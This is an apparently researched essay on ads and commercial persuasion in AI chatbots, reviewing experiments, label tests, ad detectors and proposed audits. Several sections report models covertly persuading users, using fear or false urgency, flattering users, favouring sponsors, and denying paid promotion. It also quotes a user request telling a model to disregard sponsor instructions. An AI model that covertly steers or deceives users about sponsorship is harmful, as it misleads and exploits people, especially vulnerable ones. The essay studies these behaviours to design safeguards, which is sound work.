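people in each group, or about 3.6 million altogether. OpenAI has enough users to manage this. University researchers couldn't, but they could ask volunteers to donate their chats and then give them money to spend in a test shop where everyone chooses something. If 25% chose the promoted product after a contextual ad and 30% after one based on their history, about 1,300 people per group would be enough. Such volunteers might be less private than other users, so the result might not apply to everyone.

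Purchases alone wouldn't show whether using the histories had helped or harmed people. The researchers should also record returns and ask people weeks later whether they would make the same choice again. They should decide in advance to look separately at people who had written about debt, illness or grief. If an ad based on Carol's history sold her a mattress she kept and liked, the company would have found her a useful product. If the extra sales came mostly from people in trouble, and they later returned the goods, that would be good evidence for what Hitzig fears, even if the average effect were small.

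## Looking for gradual changes in belief

Experiments on single ads can't detect an influence that builds up over months. Suppose Daniel, the birdwatcher, asks a chatbot about kettles in January and reads that cheap appliances rarely last. The chatbot gives him similar advice about rain jackets in March and suitcases in June. Each remark is sensible, but by December he may believe that expensive goods are generally worth the money, without knowing where he got the idea. That belief would benefit every premium brand that advertises to him. Qiu and Mei describe four levels of commercial influence, and the fourth is a lasting change in preferences like this one.

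### How a slow shift could happen

People who fear this kind of shift usually point first to users' growing trust in the chatbot. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants in every group felt closer to the chatbot over time and thought it more competent and useful. Flattery may also increase trust. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50% more than other people did, and users trusted those chatbots more.

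A trusted adviser can then shift someone's beliefs by choosing what to mention. Nothing Daniel read was false, but the chatbot never mentioned the cheap kettles that last for years. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that true statements are enough to change beliefs. The chatbots in the study could talk people into conspiracy theories, but were far less effective when told to provide only accurate information. This finding may not apply to products, because there are many more facts in favor of an expensive suitcase than in favor of a conspiracy theory.

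Daniel also has no obvious moment to object. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) uses "drift" to mean a gradual, often unnoticed shift away from where a person would otherwise have stayed. Daniel could reject the advice about kettles, but he would have to compare dozens of chats to see the pattern.

Repetition matters only if the effects last. Suppose each week's chats push a belief by an amount e, and a share r of the accumulated effect survives until the next week. After n weeks the total is

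e + er + er² + … = e(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

If nothing fades, a weekly push of 0.01 standard deviations adds up to 0.52 in a year. If a fifth of the effect fades every week, r is 0.8 and the total never passes 0.05, however long Daniel keeps chatting. How worrying slow persuasion is therefore depends heavily on how quickly people return to their old views. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgement that had grown two weeks later, but other evidence points to fading.

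### Eight weeks of covert argument

The most direct test so far concerns politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, describe a field experiment on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. They chose this topic because few Americans have settled opinions about it and it is easy to bring up when people talk about jobs or money.

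The researchers recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and built a chatbot for them, with web search, voice and image features. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it, and those who already used another AI could bring their preferences with them. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

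- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their existing view of basic income for eight weeks.
- Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- The other 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The chatbot had secret instructions to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. For example, after advising someone on how to budget on irregular pay, it might add that a guaranteed income would make the bad months easier. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

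| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Where someone at the 50th percentile would end up | 51st percentile | 64th percentile |
| Change in support for paying adults $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The percentiles are based on the assumption that opinions follow a bell curve. If 100 people were lined up from least to most favourable towards the chatbot's position, eight weeks of covert persuasion would move a person in the middle past about one other person, and a single open conversation would move them past 14.

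The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues also asked one question about basic income every week. They found no significant effect in any week and no clear sign that the effect was growing. That counts against the idea that small pushes steadily add up, at least over two months.

### Why the covert arguments did so little

One reason is that the chatbot seldom got the chance to bring up basic income. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, and the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of them, or about two per person. After five weeks, two thirds of the group hadn't seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's version of the platform, but 40% of the covert group still never saw a mention. Other political subjects would have been even harder to raise, since abortion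 came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%.

But the rarity of persuasive conversations doesn't fully explain the small effect. Being in the covert group made a person 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. If the instructions affected only the people who had such a conversation, the average effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

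The remarks were probably too slight to have much effect. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences naming basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Their effect may also have faded. It was about 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, compared with 0.06 among those who had one within a week. These people weren't chosen at random, so the difference is only suggestive evidence of fading.

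An earlier test on the same platform gives better evidence that the effect fades. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, it secretly presented only the case that social media is good for mental health, while the others got a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and nine weeks after the test ended it was 0.03, which could easily be chance. The effect shrank by nearly a fifth each week, close to the rate at which Daniel's total would stop at five times the weekly push. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that a company would have to keep repeating its message just to maintain a change in opinion.

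Velez and colleagues expect that more forceful arguments would drive users away. Even with these restrained remarks, the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to recommend it, although they used it about as much as the others. A company might still persuade people more effectively than the researchers did, because it could train a model to persuade instead of just changing its instructions. The participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which may have put them on guard.

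### What changes when the subject is a product

A chatbot has many more chances to promote products than to promote basic income, because people often ask it about meals, trips and repairs. If it could promote something in a fifth of conversations, a person with 65 conversations would see 13 promotions instead of two. It also wouldn't have to change the subject, since the name of a hotel can answer a question about where to stay, while a remark about basic income is an aside in a chat about budgeting. Hidden promotion of products would therefore be more like the social media test, in which participants were already discussing the subject, than like the main experiment.

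It also matters less in advertising if the effect fades, because someone choosing a hotel may book it within minutes, whereas a change of opinion about basic income has to last until an election to be useful to a campaign. The book experiment showed that a chatbot instructed to persuade can have a large effect in one session.

That makes immediate steering a more plausible danger than slow change. More openings did not make people easier to persuade about basic income, and users can check what they have read about a product by using it. If Daniel buys a cheap kettle and it lasts ten years, he has evidence against the chatbot's advice.

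Gradual persuasion may still work by changing general attitudes to spending. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. A company funded by advertising would earn more if its chatbot recommended thrift less often, and it could make that change without the chatbot naming any brands. There is no evidence that any company has done so.

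### How often a model manipulates and how often it works

The chatbot in the basic income experiment argued covertly, but it wasn't instructed to use guilt or fear. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, tested such tactics in single conversations. It distinguishes a model's propensity, or how often it uses manipulative tactics, from its efficacy, or how often people change their beliefs or behaviour as a result of talking to it. A model can use manipulative tactics often without changing what people believe or do.

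The researchers studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or compared two invented health supplements. One group read information cards that favoured one side. A second talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side but was told not to deceive anyone. A third talked to the same model, which this time was told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency.

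In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The next table shows the share of people who switched sides among those who started on the opposite side.

| Subject | Information cards | Hidden goal only | Orders to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
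| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In conversations about policy, more than tripling the rate of manipulative replies made no significant difference to how many people switched sides. Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it cast doubt on their sources of information or maligned other groups. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Still, a regulator who only counted tactics could misjudge which systems are persuasive.

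The supplement test comes closest to advertising, because people could give up part of their bonus for a trial of the product. About 11% did so after talking to the manipulative model, and about 10% in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be chance. The model was better at changing what people said they preferred than at getting them to pay for a supplement. It did influence how people used real money in the finance test, where 62% of those who had talked to it put bonus money into their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two, so a company can't assume that a result from the UK will hold in India.

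These figures don't measure the effect of manipulation alone. The comparison group read cards instead of talking to an honest chatbot, so part of the model's advantage may come from conversation itself, which lets people ask how a fund works. The count of tactics is also uncertain because another language model did the counting. It agreed with experts on 95% of clear cases, but with ordinary human raters on only 57% of difficult ones.

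### Persuasion without instructions

Chatbots may also influence people without being told to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, using questions adapted from Reddit and a language model playing the user. The chatbot was instructed to be persuasive in some conversations and given only minimal instructions in the others. With minimal instructions, 7,654 of its 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of popular Reddit comments on the same questions.

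The most common technique was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of replies. Explaining why a persistent cough needs a doctor, for example, would count as one. Much of this is ordinary rational persuasion, and Poungpeth and colleagues warn that finding a technique in a message doesn't show that the message persuades anyone. The audit couldn't measure any change in belief because no real users took part.

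Framing is more relevant to advertising, but it appeared in about a third of the replies even though nobody had paid for it, so framing alone doesn't reveal a hidden sponsor. A drop in techniques that encourage users to reflect might be a better sign. When the models were told to persuade, these techniques fell from about 21% of replies to 4%, while framing rose by 18 percentage points.

The models also behaved differently with people who seemed vulnerable. In conversations about mental health, they offered encouragement in 53% of replies, compared with 20% overall. Encouragement is often kind and appropriate, but it could also confirm a harmful belief or make someone rely on the chatbot more.

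### A small effect on a billion people

The covert experiment is good evidence that chatbots can't quietly rewrite people's opinions in a couple of months. AI can persuade people in the open, though. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found it nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children. However, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI has had the influence outside experiments that the experimental results would suggest.

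Even a small effect can matter when it reaches enough people. Covert persuasion that changed the minds of 1% of a billion users would affect ten million people. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect of the size they found could matter in a close election. Akbulut and colleagues point out that minor harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society.

The argument's arithmetic is sound, but the 1% is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the change in support runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the true total could be nothing or several times ten million. Rival companies might also push people in different directions. The same argument applies to campaign ads, which also reach millions and whose small effect Velez and colleagues compare to their own result. Chatbots are unusual because their influence could be hidden and one company could direct it at everyone at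 once. The possible total is a good reason for a regulator to require checks, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular user, such as Daniel, has been manipulated.

Nobody has tested years of covert influence. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) measured the beliefs of 1,035 people only immediately after manipulative conversations. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which people's preferences about emotional support from AI shifted over 28 days of daily conversations with ChatGPT. But the chatbot wasn't promoting anything, and four weeks is much shorter than the years of chats that worry Hitzig.

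No one has tested covert persuasion on people who depend emotionally on a chatbot. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that when a chatbot is the main place where someone deals with distress, its framing can shape how they understand themselves, and their independent judgement may erode without any single conversation causing it. The basic income experiment offers only a hint about such users. The effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who already trusted the platform and 0.021 among the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

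A company could test for gradual influence by introducing planned changes to its chatbot at randomly chosen times for different users, and surveying those who had agreed to take part. If people who had used the new version longer held different views on the subjects it treated differently from the old one, the company would have evidence of gradual influence without having set out to manipulate anyone. This would be safer than an experiment that secretly tried to change lonely people's beliefs for years, which would be hard to justify.

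## Testing whether users notice promotion and can resist it

On the hidden-influence account, an ad that users can easily recognise and discount doesn't manipulate them. A company can therefore answer some of its critics by labelling its ads, but only if the labels work. Suppose a chatbot recommends a mattress to Carol and the word "Sponsored" appears underneath. A test of that label has to measure:

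- whether she sees it
- whether she understands that the chatbot is trying to sell her something
- whether this changes what she chooses

She might see the word without realising that it applies to the chatbot's advice. Or she might understand that it does and still buy the mattress, because she likes it or can't tell how much of the praise to ignore.

### Ads woven into answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first tests of personalised ads inside a chatbot's answers in *GenAI Advertising*, later published as *Ads that Talk Back* (2025). They built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and connected it to an advertising system. As a person chatted, a language model inferred their age, occupation, interests and personality. The system picked a product related to the topic, then instructed the chatbot to mention it "subtly and smoothly", add a link and adapt the pitch to the person.

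The researchers recruited 179 Americans, who thought the study was about chatbot personalities. They spent about half an hour using the chatbot for tasks such as planning a weekend away or drafting a cover letter. Some saw no ads, some saw unlabelled ads and some saw labelled ones. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, which made six groups of 28 to 31 people. The label was a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each answer that contained an ad. Clicking it opened an explanation of the ad and the profile behind it.

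About half of the 58 people shown the label didn't notice it, and no more than four clicked on it. A larger share noticed brands in the answers (between 67% and 88% of each ad group), but many didn't recognise them as ads. One participant assumed that Coursera and LinkedIn had come up because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertising links for references, which made the answers look better sourced.

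People who used GPT-4o with unlabelled ads rated it as more credible and helpful than did people who used it without ads. Ratings were lower when the ads were labelled, but still higher than without ads. This evidence is weak because the groups were small and some scales were unreliable. When the researchers later asked participants about advertising in chatbots, 26 raised manipulation as a drawback. People may have objected only once they knew about the ads, or the questions may have prompted the objection.

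About 18 participants asked the chatbot about the ads, many more than clicked on the label. Most wanted it to leave the ads out. GPT-4o tended to comply, while GPT-3.5 often struggled to. One participant asked the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and it answered no. Asking the chatbot is therefore a natural way to check for promotion, but users can't rely on its answer.

### A warning that halved persuasion

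Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a much more explicit warning, though on political opinions instead of purchases. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. The researchers chose policies on which people had been relatively easy to persuade in an earlier experiment. They instructed the chatbot to use facts and evidence and not to reveal its goal. All participants knew that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the chat.

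The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group got no notice. Another saw a card explaining that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot, not a person. The card stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds, and banners above and below the chat repeated this. The notice followed the principle behind a European Union rule, in force since 2 August 2026, that users must know when they are talking to an AI.

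The last group saw the same card with an extra warning: "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The card also described the position the chatbot would argue for, its method, and its instruction not to admit what it was doing, and reproduced part of its instructions. The banners during the chat repeated that the chatbot was instructed to change the person's opinion.

| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
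|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and warning about intent | 6.3 points |

The AI label failed because it gave people no new information. Almost everyone in all three groups knew they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of the people who got no notice wrongly remembered seeing a label. The failure wasn't due to people overlooking the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards.

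The warning about intent reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw it were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, and they argued back more in their heads. The researchers measured this after measuring opinions, so the results are consistent with awareness causing the resistance but can't prove it. People who saw the warning wrote slightly more messages than those without any notice, so they didn't resist by leaving early.

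Half of the effect remained even though people had read the chatbot's instructions. This doesn't necessarily mean the warning failed, because the chatbot mostly offered evidence, and good evidence should still influence people who know why they are hearing it. The warning also made people think worse of the campaign and support stronger penalties against it, so few advertisers would voluntarily give one like it.

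### Why the "Sponsored" label did less

The warning and labels in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues had no clear effect on which books readers chose. We can compare the two experiments by how much of the chatbot's persuasive effect each notice removed.

| Experiment | Effect without the notice | Reduction with the notice | Share of the effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 34.4 points more than placement alone | 5.7 points | 17% (from a 44% cut to an 11% increase) |
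| Policies | 12.6 points | 6.8 points | 54% (from a 35% cut to a 73% cut) |

The ranges in brackets come from the confidence intervals for the reductions, and are rough because they treat the effects without a notice as exact. The ranges barely overlap. The book label may have worked better than its 17% suggests, but it probably didn't halve the effect, so the size of the experiment can't be the whole explanation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did have a more sensitive test, with about 500 people in each group. They also measured opinions before and after the chat, which removes much of the variation between people, while Salvi and colleagues had only one choice from each reader.

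The timing of the warnings probably explains little, because people in both experiments got a warning before the chat and reminders during it, although the political card also made people wait ten seconds.

The wording differed more. Readers learned which books the chatbot was promoting, but not that it might criticize the others. People in the political experiment learned the chatbot's goal, how it would pursue that goal and that it would hide it. Because they learned all three at once, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

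How well a warning works may also depend on the topic. A voter who distrusts a political campaign can keep the opinion she already had, but a reader who distrusts a chatbot still has to choose a book, and most of what she knows about the alternatives may come from the same chatbot. She may also want the sponsored book no matter who promotes it. Carol is more like the reader than the voter when she shops for a mattress, so we can't assume that a warning about intent would halve the effect of an ad.

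Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. Half of the shoppers would see only a "Sponsored" label, and the rest would also read that the chatbot is instructed to praise the sponsored mattress and raise doubts about its rivals. If the effect were as large as the one on books and the longer warning halved it, about 135 people per group should be enough to detect the difference, by the rule of thumb used for the boots ad. The test should run for several weeks, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may stop responding to a notice once they are used to it.

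### Moving the ad around the answer

The position of an ad also changes how people judge it. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 258 conversations, each with a chatbot's answer and a matching ad. They placed the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, both with and without a "Sponsored" marker. People compared two positions at a time and made 18,576 judgements about, among other things, which version read more smoothly, which made the ad easier to notice, which seemed less manipulative and which they preferred overall.

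The researchers converted the overall preferences into scores that add up to 1, so four equally popular positions would each score 0.25.

| Position of the ad | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Early in the answer | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Late in the answer | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.28 | 0.36 |

If we ignore ties, a position with score *a* beats one with score *b* in a share *a*/(*a* + *b*) of comparisons. By this formula, people preferred an unlabelled ad late in the answer to an unlabelled ad after the answer about 56% of the time. When the ads were labelled, people preferred the one after the answer about 59% of the time. Labelling may reverse the preference because an ad that could otherwise pass as part of the answer then feels like an interruption.

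Ads before the answer were easy to notice but the least popular. If a company adjusts unlabeled ads to please users, it could end up hiding them in the text because people complain less about ads there. With labels, people liked the ad best after the answer and thought they would be most likely to click on it there. That supports the layout ChatGPT uses now.

The results don't show whether people would notice these ads in ordinary use, because the participants knew there was an ad to look for. They also can't show whether a label makes people like an ad less, because the scores only compare positions within each column. Ai and colleagues tried using eight leading AI models as judges instead of people. Even the steadiest model gave inconsistent verdicts on about a quarter of the pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions, so companies will have to ask users how they respond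 to a label.

### Software that looks for hidden ads

*Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response*, written for Inside Retail by two of the researchers behind the study of woven-in ads, advises readers to check for hidden ads by looking for faint labels and sudden changes of tone, and to be more suspicious of little-known brands than of famous ones. The advice about brands is risky because famous companies also buy ads, and it would have reassured the participant who trusted the mentions of LinkedIn.

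Software might do better, but ordinary ad blockers rely on web addresses and page code, which don't help when the ad is a sentence in an answer. For *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained seven detectors on answers from AI search services, some of which contained ads that language models had added. They then tested whether advertisers could escape detection by changing their style. The new ads were either overt or covert, and appealed either to emotions or to reasons. A covert, rational ad might mention a laptop as one sensible option and add that its battery lasts all day.

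| Detector | Ads like those in training | Overt, emotional ads | Covert, rational ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, which checks which words appear in a sentence | 91% | 71% | 43% |
| MiniLM, a small language model that reads pairs of sentences | 94% | 93% | 63% |
| ModernBERT, a larger model that classifies each word in context | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The table shows the share of ads that three of the detectors found. Newer language models wrote the ads in the last two columns. Emotional ads were generally easier to detect, perhaps because they need extra words to create a mood. ModernBERT worked well on almost all the ads, but it needs more computing power than some phones have. The random forest could run on nearly any device, but missed more than half of the covert, rational ads.

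False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice than in the test, where almost a third of the answers contained ads. Suppose only 30 answers in 1,000 contain a covert, rational ad. At the error rates in the test, the random forest would find 13 of them and wrongly flag about 52 other answers, so four out of five of its alarms would be false. ModernBERT would find nearly all 30 and wrongly flag about two answers.

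A blocker also has to remove the ad without damaging the answer, and ModernBERT was less good at this. In the covert, rational ads, it marked the exact boundaries of only about 69% of the parts it had to find, such as the product's name or the claims about it. A blocker based on it might leave part of an ad behind or delete some useful advice.

All of these ads were added to finished answers. In the slanted comparison of mattresses that Carol read, the payment affected which complaints the chatbot mentioned, so there is no added sentence to find. Heineking and colleagues haven't yet tested answers that an advertiser influenced while the chatbot was writing them.

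### What users can type

Users can also try to change the chatbot's answer. Maier and colleagues repeated Wu and colleagues' flight-booking test with one of four short requests added to the user's message. They counted how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Request | Ten openly available models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
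| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Asking for a table worked best, cutting GPT-4o's rate from 45% to zero. An instruction to act only in the customer's interest, which the booking site could give, cut it to 26%. Asking for an independent adviser worked least well, perhaps because some models treated the request as role play and kept following the company's instructions.

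However, the best request combines a table with an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, which was never the sponsored one. The researchers didn't test a table without that instruction, so we don't know how much the table itself helped. Price is a reasonable way to choose between similar flights, but Carol also cares whether a mattress will sag. A chatbot that favours a sponsor could give her a neat table that omits the complaints.

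Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the method works "only if the user knows to write it". Few people would, because they would first have to suspect that the chatbot was favouring someone. The models did little to alert them. In a related test where the user asked for a different airline, GPT-4o did not make the sponsorship clear in 71% of the cases where it brought up the sponsored flight. Many people also ask for a recommendation because they don't want to compare the options themselves. Maier and colleagues suggest teaching the method in schools, which would cost far less than retraining every chatbot.

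The researchers don't expect their four requests to help with the most harmful products. When they repeated the payday-lender test, without the requests, the two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the ten other models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers doubt that someone in serious money trouble can shop around. A table of lenders might help Carol find the cheapest loan, but she wouldn't learn from it that she might be better off asking her creditors for more time.

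## Choosing safeguards and checking that they hold

The requests that Maier and colleagues tested protect only the few users who think to type them, so most protection has to come from companies and governments. Each safeguard addresses only some of the dangers and has a downside for someone. A company under pressure may also quietly let a safeguard weaken, so it matters whether outsiders could detect the change.

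### Choosing ads from the current chat alone

The ad in Carol's recipe chat used her old conversations about insomnia, so a rule that allowed only contextual ads would have prevented it. The rule would also stop a company from studying months of chats to learn which worries make her spend. It may not make ads much less persuasive, since using personal data to tailor the wording of messages has added little persuasive power in experiments so far. It could reduce their relevance more, because a company that ignores old chats can't know that Carol bought a mattress last week.

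The current chat can be as private as the old ones. *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* (2026) describes a test in which a user searched Apple's app store for topics related to health, sexuality and religion. Personalised ads were turned off, but the first result was still an ad that matched the sensitive topic. Apple states that ads may depend on the search even with that setting off. A contextual rule would likewise let a chatbot match ads to the current chat, so it wouldn't protect Carol while she was writing about her debts.

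The rule could also fail if old information reached the ad software indirectly, for example through answers that reflect what the chatbot remembers. Researchers could check this by randomly giving some accounts a history of chats about insomnia and others a history of chats about gardening, then having every account ask for the same pasta recipe. If the insomnia group got clearly more mattress ads, the old chats would still be affecting the choice of ads.

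### Keeping ads away from sensitive topics and minors

A ban on ads near sensitive topics addresses the danger that a contextual rule misses, but somebody has to define the topics. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how ChatGPT could recognise them among the billions of personal questions it receives. Carol, who has been sleeping badly and has lost her job, might ask whether she can claim benefits. Her question concerns money, work and perhaps health. OpenAI gives health, mental health and politics as examples of sensitive topics, so a chat about debt might still attract a loan ad. A broader ban would cost OpenAI revenue and sometimes hide useful ads, such as one for free debt advice.

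Meta has promised not to use AI chats about health, political views or sexual orientation for advertising. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear how the company will handle these topics in practice.

Counting ads near shopping questions can't show whether a company keeps such a rule. Deda found ads on 28.76% of ChatGPT prompts about news and politics, and 6.8% in Google's AI Mode. But many of those prompts were about newspaper subscriptions, which OpenAI could reasonably treat as shopping. A better test would use messages that the rule clearly covers, such as a first-person account of depression. If the true rate of ads is p, the chance of seeing none in n messages is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So researchers who sent 3,000 such messages and saw no ads could be fairly confident that the true rate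 was below 0.1%.

Bans on advertising to minors can work, at least for formal ads. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes an audit of TikTok with six simulated accounts. Of the accounts interested in fitness, the adult's received 301 formal ads and the minor's received none. Of those interested in gaming, the adult's received 207 and the minor's received 7. The researchers counted undisclosed ads separately, because a ban on formal ads doesn't stop someone from promoting a product without a label. In a chatbot, the equivalent would be unlabeled promotion inside the answer.

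OpenAI's ban depends on guessing users' ages. It will miss a 15-year-old who borrows her father's account, and it may mistake some adults for children. Asking everyone for identification would reduce both errors, but people would have to hand over more private information. Auditors could estimate the error rate by recruiting families who agree to let them check which members see ads.

### Keeping ads out of the answers

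Keeping ads separate from answers is meant to prevent cases like the slanted answer about mattresses. The company gives up a lot of persuasive power by doing this, since persuasion inside the chat affected readers' choice of books far more than placement did. Separating them on the screen isn't enough, because an ad shown below an answer can still influence it if the model's input included the ad.

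Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports that researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 AI models 33 clinical cases written by physicians. They presented each case either alone or just after a real, clearly labelled drug ad. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it.

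The ads mostly changed which of several appropriate treatments the models recommended, and did not clearly increase recommendations of poor ones. The models mentioned the ad in only 29.9% of a sample of written answers. When they didn't, a patient would see sensible advice and have no reason to suspect an advertiser's influence. No patients took part, so the study can't show whether anyone would have taken a different drug.

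OpenAI's separate ad system, which EconoTimes describes, normally keeps ads away from ChatGPT. But if Carol shared the mattress ad with ChatGPT and asked about it, the maker's claims would enter the conversation much as the drug ads did. OpenAI could reduce the risk by having ChatGPT look for independent information before it answers.

Commercial influence could also enter through training. If a company rewarded its chatbot for answers that led to sales, the model would learn to favour them, and keeping the ad software separate wouldn't prevent this. The NYU Stern Center therefore suggests that regulators require a strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that train the model to serve users. This would make the company somewhat less efficient, and outsiders would need to see its training goals to check that the separation holds.

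### Testing whether ads alter the answers

Outsiders can still test the answers. A fair test compares accounts that differ only in whether they have ads:

1. Find shopping prompts that often bring up ads, and list the brands that advertise on each one.
2. Create new free accounts with the same country, age and settings, and no chat history.
3. Choose half of the accounts at random and turn their ads off, which free users can do in exchange for fewer daily messages.
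4. Send the same prompts from both groups at the same times. Keep every account within the smaller message allowance, in case the chatbot switches models when an account reaches its limit.
5. Check whether each answer names a brand on that prompt's list, without knowing which group the answer came from.

The researchers have to draw up the list in advance, because nobody can see which brand would have advertised to an account that was shown no ads.

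Deda found the advertiser's name in 4.44% of the answers above its ad, so 5% is a reasonable starting point. The 4.44% doesn't show that advertising had any influence, because a mattress company advertises on questions about mattresses, where a chatbot might name it anyway. A brand's fame could also mislead an observer. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) collected 19,200 answers from three AI search engines to measure how a brand's mention rate, the share of answers that name it, varies with its popularity. Famous brands can afford more ads, so comparing advertisers with other companies may just compare famous brands with obscure ones. Random assignment avoids this problem because the same brands are on the list for both groups.

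Suppose ads raise the mention rate from 5% to 6%. By the rule of thumb used for the boots ad, each group needs

16 × 0.055 × 0.945 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 8,300 answers

This assumes the influence affects every answer. If it affects only answers that carry an ad, and about 26% of answers do, as in Deda's sample, the average rise is about a quarter of a point.

| Effect of the ads | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|
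| A rise from 35% to 47.6%, as in the drug study | About 240 |
| A rise from 5% to 6% in all answers | About 8,300 |
| The same rise, but only in the 26% of answers with an ad | About 116,000 |

This is why the first step selects prompts that often bring up ads. The researchers also need many accounts, because a company may be testing different versions of its chatbot on different users. If each account provides 100 answers and the correlation between answers from the same account is 0.01, the test needs about twice as many answers as it would if the answers were independent (1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99). This is still feasible, since the ChatGPT audit reported by Communicate Online included several times as many conversations, though from fewer accounts.

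Comparing free accounts, which have ads, with paid ones, which don't, would be easier, but the results are misleading if the two plans run different models. A stronger paid model might search more websites and list seven mattresses where the free one lists four, so it would name any given brand more often. That difference could hide an increase in mentions caused by ads on the free plan. If the free model named more brands instead, ads would seem to have influenced its answers even if they hadn't. Researchers could also compare the two plans before and after a brand began to advertise, but only if the chatbot company hadn't changed either model in between.

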